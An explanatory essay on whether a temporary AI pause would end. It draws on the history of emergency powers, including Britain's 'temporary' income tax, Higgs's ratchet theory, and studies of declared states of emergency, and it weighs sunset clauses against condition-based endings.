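# Emergency powers that outlast their crisis, and whether a temporary AI pause would end

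## What does it mean for an AI pause to be temporary?

An emergency power is a power that a government may use only because of a declared or claimed crisis, such as a war or an epidemic. Governments usually promise to give these powers back. Some lapse on time, legislatures renew others for decades, and some become ordinary law. Some scholars think state power usually grows in a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back, which they call the ratchet effect. An AI pause is a temporary suspension of training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. It would raise the same problem because the government that imposed it would have to enforce it.

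Several groups proposed steps of this kind in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 staff of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI, though not for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

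### Declarations, moratoria and bans

A state of emergency is a formal declaration that activates emergency powers, usually for a limited and renewable period. It has legal force only when made by someone the law authorises to make it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) says that Senator Sanders "declared a national emergency over AI" late in 2026, but his speech activated no emergency powers, because in the United States the president makes the legal declaration. A legislature can also grant emergency powers directly by statute, without any declaration.

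A moratorium is a halt to an activity, and an emergency power is an authority that can impose one. The two often go together, but companies could also observe a moratorium voluntarily, or a legislature could impose one by ordinary law without invoking a crisis. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres to buy time for federal rules.

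A moratorium also differs from a ban, which has no promised end. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that lawmakers in the US and the UK have sought bans on superintelligent AI. The Sanders–Casar bill would "permanently" ban superintelligence and "temporarily" pause advanced AI, according to the press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The two measures may be hard to keep separate, because Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer who waited out the pause could find that the next system fell under the ban.

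Unlike a pause, a slowdown doesn't stop development, so it has no clear end, and it is hard to tell whether anyone has broken a promise to end it. ABC News noted in *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) that Amodei and Altman were urging a slower pace while still advancing their own technology.

### Two ways to end, and what happens if nobody acts

A measure with a date-based ending stops after a stated period, usually through a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An example would be a law that forbade AI training above some threshold until 1 January 2029. A measure with a condition-based ending stops when somebody judges that a stated condition has been met, however long that takes. An example would be a law that forbade the same training until a regulator certified that developers could control the resulting systems.

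A pause with a fixed end date may expire while the danger remains. If the pause instead lasts until a condition is met, it may never end, because the condition may never be met or the people who judge it may have reasons not to find that it has been.

The default rule determines whether a pause lapses or continues if nobody acts, and the word "temporary" in a bill's title does not show which default the drafters chose. If a legislature is deadlocked, a pause with a sunset clause ends because there is no majority to renew it, while a pause that runs until a regulator has issued rules continues if the regulator has not issued them. Drafters can also make a pause with a date continue by default, or a pause with a condition lapse. A law might set a review for 2029 but leave the pause in force unless the legislature votes to repeal it. Another might require a regulator to certify every six months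 that the danger persists, and end the pause if the regulator fails to do so.

### Britain's temporary income tax

British income tax has had a condition-based ending and several date-based ones, and over more than two centuries the results have differed sharply.

William Pitt the Younger introduced income tax to pay for war with France. His Act received royal assent on 9 January 1799 and took effect that April. Parliament repealed the tax in 1802, after the Treaty of Amiens, and revived it in 1803 when the fighting resumed (Thornley, 2015, *Permanently temporary*). The revived tax was to last until a set day after the ratification of a definitive peace treaty. The *Income Tax Act 1805* kept this condition, stating that the duties would run through the war and up to the next 6 April after ratification, "and no longer" (Irish Statute Book). This is a good condition because ratification is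 a public event with a date, so a minister short of money cannot easily argue that it has not happened.

When peace came in 1815, the government wanted to keep the income tax to reduce a national debt of more than £700 million. Landowners, merchants, manufacturers and bankers objected, and opponents sent the House of Commons almost 400 petitions. The government lost the vote on 18 March 1816 and gave the tax up, according to UK Parliament's *Income tax abolished and reintroduced*. The margin was 238 to 201, though the Treasury had expected that morning to win by 40. The tax ended after the war, much as Parliament had promised, but it took an organised opposition to hold ministers to that promise.

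Sir Robert Peel brought the income tax back in 1842. This time the crisis was a budget deficit in its sixth year, and the new Act was set to expire on 6 April 1845. Peel was fairly open that this might not be long enough. According to *Postscript*, The Spectator's report of his speech, the government thought the tax would probably have to continue for five years, but he would "in the first instance" propose three.

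On 8 April 1842 a member of Parliament tried to present a petition from 308 Londoners who had little doubt that a proposed three-year tax would last much longer and that its rate would rise. By long practice, the House refused petitions against a tax it was still considering. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the record of that day's debates, members argued over whether the House could receive this one, then adjourned the question.

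At the same sitting, an opposition speaker pointed out that the deficit was about £2.57 million and Peel's new taxes would raise about £4.38 million, so the deficit could not be the whole reason for them. Peel meant to spend much of the surplus on lowering customs duties, on some 750 articles by The Spectator's account. To end the tax, a later government would therefore have to close the deficit and also replace the revenue lost from those cuts.

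The Londoners were right on both counts. In 1853 William Gladstone, then chancellor, announced a new end date for the income tax, 5 April 1860. The Crimean War intervened, and in his 1860 budget he had to raise the rate from seven pence in the pound to ten. Thornley adds that Gladstone promised repeal in the 1874 election and lost. No government has abolished the tax since.

Even so, income tax has never become permanent in law. It expires every 5 April, and Parliament imposes it again in the annual Finance Act, most recently for 2026–27. If the Act is late, a stopgap rule dating from 1913 lets the government keep collecting the tax for some months after it expires, as Age of Revolution's *Income tax?* (2018) explains.

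According to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, the constitutional reason for renewing Britain's income tax every year is to keep core revenue under the control of the Commons. A columnist in Taxation's *This week's opinion* (2022) suspected a more practical reason, that the Treasury likes having a guaranteed Finance Act every year and might lose its slot in some years if the tax did not need one. On either account the renewal is useful, but not as a way of deciding whether Britain should have an income tax. The tax brings in about a third of government revenue, so no chancellor could let it lapse.

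The tax is still formally temporary but has become permanent in practice, and the same could happen to an AI pause with a yearly renewal vote. The comparison is limited, though, because a government has a financial reason to renew a tax. A pause would raise no money and would cost the state some of the revenue from a growing industry, so if it were kept going, it would be for some other reason.

### Three outcomes that people run together

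Critics who doubt that a pause would be temporary may fear that the halt itself might never end, that the body enforcing it might outlast it with its powers intact, or that officials might use those powers for other purposes. Evidence for one of these fears is not evidence for the others. For example, a count of expired measures would treat a halt lifted on the promised day as a success, even if the government kept every inspector.

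A permanent halt would matter most to people who expect a great deal from advanced AI. Casar spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs while defending the bill, Roll Call reported. Some people expect far more than that, and hold that losing it for good would be a catastrophe even if nobody died, because every later generation would go without. On this view, a permanent halt is far worse than a long one. A twenty-year halt would be a grave loss for people who fell ill during it and could have had better treatment, but their grandchildren would still get the technology. A critic therefore has to show that the renewals would never end, not just that legislators would probably renew a pause once or twice. The halt would also have to hold nearly everywhere, since a pause in one country leaves others free to carry on. That was a distant prospect in September 2026, when the White House science adviser,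 Michael Kratsios, speaking at the UN Security Council, rejected both a pause and new global governance, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

The halt could also end while the body enforcing it stays. The 1805 Act contained a mild version of this. When the tax stopped, officials were to keep the powers they needed to finish outstanding assessments and collect arrears. Those powers were limited because the arrears would eventually run out. An agency that policed an AI pause would have a less clear endpoint. It would probably need to know where large stocks of computing hardware were and who was using them, and it would need some means of stopping a forbidden training run. The danger that justified these powers might well remain after the halt ended.

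Someone who counts only the lost benefits of AI could accept that result, since research would have resumed, but someone who fears lasting coercion would at least need to know much more about the agency. A state that can see and stop any large computation has a means of control that its citizens may be unable to take back. If they never could, the loss would be as permanent as the loss of the technology. But many regulators have outlived the disasters that led to their creation without generally being considered tyrannical. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill would say that it is meant to create a lasting department, and that the pause gives the department time to start work. The dispute is about which powers would last, and whether courts, legislatures and voters could still remove them.

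The spread of powers to other purposes is harder to predict. Nobody in 1799 proposed an income tax to pay for lower customs duties, but Peel used it partly for that in 1842. In an AI pause, officials might use a power to inspect data centres to watch political opponents, or use licences to protect favoured companies from competitors. This could begin while the halt was still in force, and an expiry date that covered only the halt would not prevent it.

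A pause that exempts the government should trouble people on both sides of the argument. A government might forbid private companies to build advanced AI but let its own laboratories continue, at first for safety research and later for policing or war. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Amodei and Altman both told the Security Council that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. A pause with this exemption would push toward that concentration of power. The world could still benefit from the technology, but a small group would decide who received the benefits, and it would have the most capable systems to help it stay in power.

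## Why might emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Some emergency powers last because they work. In *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013), Austen Givens, then a doctoral student at King's College London, listed this first among the reasons why anti-terrorism laws persist. Repealing a law that prevents attacks would make the country more vulnerable again, and a law aimed at one group may also help against others. It is harder to explain why a government would keep a power that the danger no longer justifies.

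### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known answer comes from the American economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that wars and depressions did much to enlarge the US government in the twentieth century. He restated the theory after the 2008 financial crisis in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), which divided the process into five phases.

In normal times, almost every important proposal has organised opponents, who can usually block or weaken it. Higgs compares the result to a logjam. Meanwhile, officials and interest groups draft plans more ambitious than they could hope to pass and promote them so that the public will find them less startling when an opportunity comes.

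Government power begins to expand when a crisis frightens people into demanding that the government do something, mostly without a definite idea of what. Officials then turn to the plans they already have. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. He says much the same of the farm lobbies and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. Groups that would normally block one another's proposals let them all through so that each can get what it wants most.

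In the maturity phase, the people running the new programmes defend them, enlarge their budgets and patch them where they cause trouble. Price controls, for example, need exceptions where they do the most harm, and somebody has to decide what those exceptions are.

When a crisis fades, people expect the burdens it brought to be lifted, and many are. But the people who run or benefit from emergency programmes give up as little as they can, sometimes by finding a new purpose for the programme. During the First World War, the US War Finance Corporation steered capital to industries that the government considered essential. After the armistice, it turned to financing exports to Europe, especially farm exports. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, which had built merchant ships for the war, became a government shipping line.

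The last phase is a new normal, in which some of the emergency agencies, laws and court rulings remain. A public that thinks the government handled the crisis well may also trust it with more. On Higgs's account, the government ends up larger than it was before the crisis, and larger than it would have been at its old rate of growth. The second comparison shows whether there has been a ratchet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government growing by 2% a year stands at 100 when a five-year crisis begins. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, though in a real case nobody could observe that number. There has been a ratchet if the government comes out of the crisis at 120, but not if it comes out at 108, even though it has grown.

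Higgs calls the quantity that grows the "true size" of government, a composite of size, scope and power. Size includes spending and staff. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes scope as the portfolio of activities that a government engages in. Power, to judge by Higgs's examples, is the ability to override people's own decisions, as conscription and price controls do. These can change separately. If a government halved its army but kept the conscription law, its budget would shrink while its power over young men stayed the same. Higgs gives no formula for combining the three, so researchers tend to count spending, which can miss a small agency with a great deal of authority.

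Higgs also thinks the ratchet works only where most people look first to the government in an emergency. He traces this attitude in the United States to the rise of the progressive movement, about a century before he wrote.

### The displacement effect

Two British economists, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, described a similar pattern a quarter of a century before Higgs's book. They found that British public spending peaked in each world war and then settled at a higher level than before. *Determinants of Government Expenditure* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) starts from the observation that people's views on what the state should provide are separate from their views on how much tax is reasonable. In settled times, views on reasonable taxes change slowly, which holds spending back even when voters want more services.

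A crisis breaks that limit. People accept taxes they would have found intolerable a few years earlier, and keep accepting them after the crisis ends. The government can then pay for things it had wanted to do before but couldn't for political reasons. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. They added that a war also creates obligations, such as veterans' pensions, and leaves the government with tasks it can't easily hand back, such as services that private charity used to finance.

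The direct costs of the two world wars do not account for the whole rise in government spending. *War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) excludes debt interest, war pensions, war-damage compensation and all defence spending from the totals. At 1900 prices, the remaining spending rose from £3.9 a head in 1910 to £6.8 in 1928, and from £9.7 in 1938 to £15.5 in 1950. National output per head rose by about 9% over the first period and by less than 2% over the second, so the government was taking a larger share of national output for civilian purposes after each war.

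Yet the same figures fit a steady trend almost as well. Civilian spending per head grew by about 3.4% a year from 1890 to 1910, before either world war, and by about 3.1% a year from 1910 to 1928. It grew by 3.6% a year from 1928 to 1938, a decade with a slump but no major war, and by 4% a year from 1938 to 1950. The wars may have sped up this growth a little, but spending also rose quickly in the periods without them.

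Public tolerance of wartime taxes doesn't always last. By 1816 the British had paid income tax for most of seventeen years, but they still campaigned successfully to abolish it. Higgs could reply that the campaign came before most people looked to the state for help, but Peacock and Wiseman's theory has no such condition. They report that people keep accepting higher taxes but say little about why.

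### Beneficiaries, habit and inertia

Once a crisis measure is in place, some people would lose something if it ended. Higgs uses the American term "iron triangle" for an alliance of the legislative committees that fund a programme, the bureau that runs it and the private groups that profit from it. His largest example is the US military, which took about 1% of national output in the fiscal year 1940 and more than 40% at the wartime peak. A return to the old budget would have forced hundreds of generals and admirals to retire. Higgs thinks this helps to explain why the armed forces so quickly saw a need for a large force to face the Soviet Union. He accepts that the Soviets threatened many Europeans and Asians but doubts that they endangered the United States itself. Someone who thought they did would see the same budgets as a sensible precaution, so the example can't show whether self-interest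 kept them high.

An emergency rule can outlast the emergency because the people who benefit from it often have more reason to fight over it than the people who pay for it. If a rule cost ten million households £2 a year each and brought a hundred firms £100,000 a year each, households would lose £20 million a year and firms would gain £10 million, for a net loss of £10 million. But a household would have little reason to spend an afternoon fighting over £2, while each firm would gain enough to hire a lobbyist. Higgs adds that people fight harder to keep a benefit than they would have fought to get it.

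The public may also grow used to a measure. When Higgs was growing up in the 1950s, the young men he knew saw the military draft much like the risk of being hit by a drunk driver, as a bad thing that sometimes happened. Nobody organised protests against it. That changed with the Vietnam War, so people can stop accepting a measure when its burden grows.

Even without habit or lobbying, a law can survive because repeal takes effort. A crisis breaks the political deadlock that had kept the law from passing, but the deadlock soon returns and blocks repeal. Higgs therefore thinks that people exploiting a crisis should prefer a new agency to a new policy, a statute to an agency, and a favourable court ruling to a statute. Richard Nixon created the Federal Energy Office to deal with the energy crisis of 1973. Congress gave its successor a statutory basis in 1974, and by 1977 there was a Department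 of Energy.

Inertia keeps a law in force unless the law is set to expire. Givens notes in the Harvard National Security Journal that leaders need almost no political capital to let a provision with a sunset clause lapse, but may need a great deal to repeal a law.

A measure can also end on time but leave behind the means of bringing it back, which a check of closing dates alone would miss. According to the Independent Institute's *Coronacrisis and Leviathan*, a blog post from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials and businesses learned economic planning during the First World War and had little use for the skill in the 1920s. When the Depression came, the government revived the War Industries Board as the National Recovery Administration and the War Finance Corporation as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Many of the new agencies' charters were copied mostly word for word from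 the wartime ones. Peel's revival of the income tax in 1842 partly fits this pattern.

### Blame

A politician risks far more by repealing an anti-terrorism law than by keeping a useless one. Givens describes a politician's nightmare, in which a legislator leads the repeal of such a law and an attack follows within a week. Even if the law would not have prevented the attack, voters will remember who "turned off the alarm system".

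A made-up example shows how much this can distort a decision. Suppose a security measure costs the public £300 million a year, counting delay and lost privacy. It cuts the yearly chance of a £10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, which prevents £100 million of expected damage a year. The public would be £200 million a year better off without the measure.

The minister in charge faces different costs. Say that keeping the measure costs her 1 point of popularity a year, because the burden falls thinly on millions of people. If the disaster happens while the measure is in force, she loses 20 points. If it happens after she has lifted the measure, she loses 200. Her expected yearly losses are:

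- if she keeps it, 1 + (1% × 20) = 1.2 points
- if she lifts it, 2% × 200 = 4 points

She keeps it, though she has judged the risk correctly and may not want more power. She would keep the measure even if it did nothing, because the chance of disaster would then be 2% either way and she would lose 1.4 points by keeping it, still well below 4.

The result comes from the unequal blame. If voters took away 20 points for a disaster whether or not the minister had lifted the measure, she would expect to lose only 0.4 points by lifting it, and she would do so. Nobody has established that real voters are ten times harsher on a minister who lifts a measure, but with the other numbers unchanged, any ratio above three to one is enough to make her keep it. Organised opposition could also change her mind if it raised the points she loses each year for keeping the measure from 1 to more than 3.8.

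### Posner and Vermeule's objection

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that accounts like these amount to a ratchet. *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) was their answer to civil libertarians who wanted US courts to enforce the constitution as strictly in an emergency as at any other time. The civil libertarians argued, among other things, that each emergency leaves the president with more power than before, so judges who defer to him during a crisis do lasting damage.

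A mechanical ratchet has a catch that lets a wheel turn forward but not back. Posner and Vermeule object that the political theory has no equivalent mechanism to let powers expand but stop them from shrinking. Officials and lobbies strong enough to keep a power from shrinking after a crisis should have been able to expand it before, and opponents strong enough to hold them back then should be able to push them back afterwards. Fear doesn't explain the difference, since fear subsides, and the powers it produced should subside with it.

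They also think the theory portrays people as implausibly short-sighted. Legislators who expected emergency powers to be permanent would presumably refuse to grant them or insist on safeguards first.

They also argue that long-term changes in technology and population explain the rise of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. Individual rights have grown too, which is hard to reconcile with a steady one-way loss of liberty. Higgs recalled in the History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) that some economists had a related complaint about his work, dismissing national emergencies as outliers around a long-run trend. The steady growth in Peacock and Wiseman's civilian figures gives that complaint some support.

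Posner and Vermeule's last argument in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) is that lasting change may be good. They trace the emancipation of American slaves to Civil War emergency policies, and Social Security to the Great Depression. A government can also learn from an emergency. The attacks of 2001 showed that airline security rested on the assumption that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the aircraft. Stricter checks that lasted after 2001 could simply reflect better information.

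One way to tell learning from a ratchet is to compare a lasting power with what a rational legislature would allow. Vermeule (2008) uses the idea of such a legislature, which revises its estimate of a risk as the evidence warrants and grants power to match. A lasting power is suspect if it goes beyond what this legislature would grant. A rational legislature would also take powers back when the evidence showed that the danger had shrunk.

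### Which mechanisms survive the objection

Habit doesn't explain why emergency powers would be harder to remove than to add, because people can also get used to living without a power once it is repealed. Most of the displacement effect has the same weakness. The exception is the point about private charity, because a charity that closed during a war may never reopen, leaving the government to do its work.

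Inertia by itself also works both ways, since it blocks new powers as well as repeals. Combined with a crisis, though, it can make powers easier to grant than to repeal. The crisis removes the usual obstacles to granting a power, but a later event rarely removes the obstacles to repealing it. A scandal over abuses might, but there may not be one when the emergency ends.

Lobbies might be stronger after a crisis than before it partly because emergency measures create new beneficiaries, such as the employees of the Emergency Fleet Corporation. But the people who pay for a measure can organise too, as British merchants and landowners did in 1816, so this explanation is convincing only where a few people gain a lot and many people lose a little.

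Fear of blame is the explanation that holds up best. It favors keeping a power, because a disaster after a repeal has an obvious culprit and a needless year of restrictions usually does not. It also doesn't require short-sightedness, since the minister in the example understands her position. And the people who foresee that a power will last are often not the people who decide. The 308 Londoners who tried to petition against Peel's three-year tax foresaw that it would last, and Parliament passed it anyway. But fear of blame can protect only measures against dangers that might return, and only if voters believe that the measures keep them safe. It could explain why a government keeps searching passengers at airports, but not why it keeps a farm subsidy.

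A temporary measure may outlast its justification after a single crisis, if something keeps the measure in place afterward. This doesn't show that state power must keep growing, which would require repeated crises that each leave some expansion behind. One paper in the symposium that Hall and Yonk introduce suggests that the rivalry between the United States and China could supply those crises, because each government's expansion is a crisis for the other and neither gets much chance to cut back. Another paper has to explain a reversal, the reduction of nuclear arsenals that began in the mid-1960s.

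### What each mechanism predicts

| If this is the main cause | Evidence should show | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Measures last when a few people gain a lot and the costs fall thinly on many | Measures that nobody profits from last just as long |
| Habit and displacement | Longer crises leave more behind, and the public goes on accepting the taxes and restrictions | Public opposition returns as soon as the danger passes |
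| Inertia | Measures that need a vote to end outlast measures that need a vote to continue | The default rule makes no difference |
| Blame | Measures against dangers that could return last, even when they do little good | Officials drop useless measures as readily against terrorism as after a finished war |
| Dormant capacity | Measures end, and a later crisis brings back close copies | Governments design each new response from scratch |
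| Learning | Measures grow or shrink as the evidence about the danger changes | Measures stay after the evidence for them has collapsed |
| Long-term trends | Powers grow at a similar rate with or without emergencies | Growth comes in steps that match the emergencies |

Nearly all of these explanations allow for some emergency powers to last, so counting the ones that did won't show which explanation is right. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more helpful. Givens notes in the Harvard National Security Journal that Republican and Democratic administrations both renewed parts of the PATRIOT Act that were about to expire. Inertia can't explain those renewals, because the provisions would have lapsed if nobody had acted. Fear of blame can explain them, but so can a sincere belief that terrorism was still a serious threat. To tell these apart, one would need to know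 whether officials also renewed the provisions that had turned out to be useless.

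## How often have emergency powers outlasted the emergency?

Nobody has listed every emergency power governments have taken and checked how many survived. Economists have instead tested whether government as a whole stays larger after a crisis, and other researchers have compared several hundred declared states of emergency. Their results give the ratchet theory some support, more for regulation than for spending.

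### Does government stay larger after a crisis?

US federal spending settled at a higher level after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression, but *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe, 1993) found clear ratchets only for the First World War and the Depression. Holcombe used figures going back to 1800 and corrected for war-related spending, which can keep a budget high for years without the government taking on any new task. He also corrected for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the year before, which can make a slowly fading shock look permanent.

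Even those two may have another cause, because they occurred around the time that the underlying growth rate of federal spending changed, early in the twentieth century. In an invented example, a government's spending starts at 100, and its growth rate rises from 1% to 4% a year for reasons unrelated to war. After ten years, spending reaches about 148, compared with about 110 on the old trend. If a war falls in that decade, an analyst who relies on the old trend will attribute the extra 38 points to a wartime ratchet. Holcombe concluded that the real puzzle was why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

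He begins his own account, in *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal* (1997), with the Progressive Era, before the First World War. Higgs also gives the progressive movement a role, so the two disagree mainly about whether its ideas needed a crisis to take effect.

Sweden's history suggests that a country can get a large government without a large crisis. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. That doesn't rule out a ratchet elsewhere, and Sweden could have copied programmes that other countries had devised in wartime. Econlib's *Government Spending* adds that a ratchet can't explain why US spending was stable for so long before 1929, or why it has grown steadily since 1953. The stability before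 1929 is hard to reconcile with Holcombe's finding of a ratchet after the First World War, perhaps because the Econlib article is about spending as a share of national output.

Four great crises in one country can't settle the question, so later researchers used panel data, which follow many countries over many years. In *War and the growth of government*, O'Reilly and Powell (2015) used all wars from 1965 to 2010 to test Higgs's theory against that of the economist Mancur Olson. Olson had argued in 1982 that a war can break up entrenched interest groups and so allow freer markets. O'Reilly and Powell found that wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government.

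This is the best statistical evidence for a ratchet, and a study of budgets alone would have missed it. But a war is a much broader event than a grant of emergency powers, and a government that goes to war may already have been tightening its control of the economy. Economic regulation is also a poor guide to powers such as detention and surveillance.

The evidence for a ratchet is weak in financial crises. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, studied 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, using crisis dates from Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They looked for changes in government five and ten years after a crisis, and separately compared countries over the forty years from 1970. Most of the effects were statistically insignificant. The clearest effect was the opposite of a ratchet, with inflation and currency crises leading to less regulation over ten years. Countries that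 spent more years in crisis did have weaker legal systems and property rights, but weak institutions could easily have caused the crises.

The study's detailed results changed between versions. In the 2014 working paper, Bologna and Young reported that government shrank after banking crises and grew after external debt crises. A version published as a book chapter, also called *Crises and government*, reports that government grew after currency crises, with a bigger increase after ten years than after five. Results that change this much probably depend on choices about data and method. The finding of no large general effect is safer to rely on than the findings for particular types of crisis.

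Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied slumps in economic growth in 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. Government spending and regulation rose more when the left was in power. Some of the crisis policies then tended to become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. Ideology alone can't easily explain this, because a right-wing successor would presumably want to undo a left-wing programme. Inertia, or organised groups that benefit from the policies, would explain it better.

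The studies of war and of financial crisis disagree partly because governments respond to the two differently. Governments at war ration and requisition goods, while those in a currency crisis often deregulate, sometimes because a foreign lender insists on it. A crisis can leave new controls behind only if officials thought controls were the remedy, as they would in an AI pause.

### What happens after a declared emergency?

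Stefan Voigt, an economist at the University of Hamburg, writes in *Contracting for Catastrophe* that about 70% of countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90% by 2000. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024), and 99 countries were under one at the beginning of May 2020. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in which constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and how, but leave open the standard for renewing it.

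In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, a chapter of the same book, Christian Bjørnskov of Aarhus University and Voigt measured how quickly countries regained their previous civil liberties and quality of institutions after each of 850 emergencies. A "fair share" did so very rapidly. Others took a long time, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

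That result could arise because governments with more to gain from an emergency have more reason to prolong its effects. But countries with dominant presidents and weak courts may be both more likely to adopt generous emergency powers and slower to restore liberties after any shock, in which case the constitution may not be the cause.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2021) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13.5%, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government had no right to make it, broke the constitution's rules while it was in force, or let it run past the constitutional limit. Only the last of these involves an emergency lasting too long, so fewer than one in seven emergencies in this dataset illegally outlasted their term. Many more could have lasted too long legally, because a compliant parliament may break no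 rule by renewing an emergency for thirty years.

Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common in autocracies than in democracies. The pandemic reversed the second pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that democracies were substantially more likely than autocracies to have unlawful Covid-19 emergencies, and that countries with a stronger rule of law were at higher risk. Perhaps courts and journalists in those countries exposed breaches that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Democratic governments may also never have faced an emergency that strained their rules so much.

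### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Emergency powers are most dangerous when they help a government avoid being voted out. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the figure was 59%.

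Lührmann and Rooney described their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They took 54 cases in which a democracy had substantially eroded or broken down from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts. They matched these cases to records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Among democracies where serious erosion coincided with an emergency, 86% eventually collapsed. Judging how much the emergencies contributed would require the same figure for democracies that eroded without one.

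A small risk is still small after a 75% increase. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5%, and more than 96 in 100 emergency years would pass without erosion starting. Over a ten-year emergency, though, the chance would add up to about 30%, compared with 18% over ten ordinary years.

The harder problem is establishing that the emergency caused the democratic decline. A leader who already intends to dismantle a democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, and an insurgency or attempted coup can lead to both the declaration and the decline. Controlling for income and inequality doesn't rule out either possibility. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this problem in the title of their earlier version, which compares an emergency to a fever because it may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause of further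 decline.

One remedy is to study natural disasters separately, as Bjørnskov and Voigt do in *State of Emergency*, since governments don't cause hurricanes. This helps only in part, because leaders still choose how to respond. Rafael Trujillo had just become president of the Dominican Republic when a hurricane struck in 1930. He used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he went on to rule for decades. A less ambitious president might have declared an emergency after the same hurricane and ended it within weeks.

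### The United States since 1933

In the early 1970s a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest in March 1933, during a run on the banks. Harry Truman had declared one in 1950 over the Korean War, and Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Together they kept about 470 special legal powers available to the president. A Good Authority article on pandemic powers notes that Truman's declaration was later used to justify sending troops to Vietnam.

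Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on the old declarations as of September 1978. Any new emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and each house of Congress was to consider every six months whether to end it. Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's consent.

In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down that last safeguard, ruling that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto it. When both houses voted in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. For decades, Congress also did not hold the six-monthly reviews.

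Jimmy Carter declared the oldest emergency under the Act on 14 November 1979 to freeze Iranian assets, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency every year since. In 2026, more than forty national emergencies were in force.

Most of these emergencies exist to support economic sanctions. Under a 1977 law, a president must usually declare an emergency before blocking a foreign government's assets, and must keep it in force for the sanctions to continue. Many Americans would support sanctions on Iran even if no one called the situation an emergency. The annual renewals therefore reflect Congress's decision to require an emergency declaration for a routine tool of foreign policy more than they reflect panic or ambition.

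Experience under the Act also suggests that inertia doesn't fully explain why emergencies last. Before 1976 an American emergency continued until someone ended it, and since then it has lapsed unless the president renews it, yet long emergencies remain common. Renewal takes only a short notice from the president, who is also the person using the power. Making emergencies lapse by default probably makes little difference when they are that easy to renew.

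### Renewal, replacement and absorption

Egypt was under a state of emergency from 1981 to 2012. It began when Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat, and parliament regularly renewed it throughout Hosni Mubarak's presidency. It ended only after an uprising removed Mubarak. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared another nationwide emergency in 2017, after bombings at two churches, and kept it in force until 2021.

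Gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people over three days in March 2022. The legislature suspended several constitutional rights for thirty days, including the right to a lawyer on arrest. It then renewed the suspension every month, and was still doing so in 2026. The police have arrested more than 80,000 people, and human rights groups have documented many arrests of people with no gang connection. Murders, which had already been falling for several years, dropped to a small fraction of their former level, and the policy is very popular.

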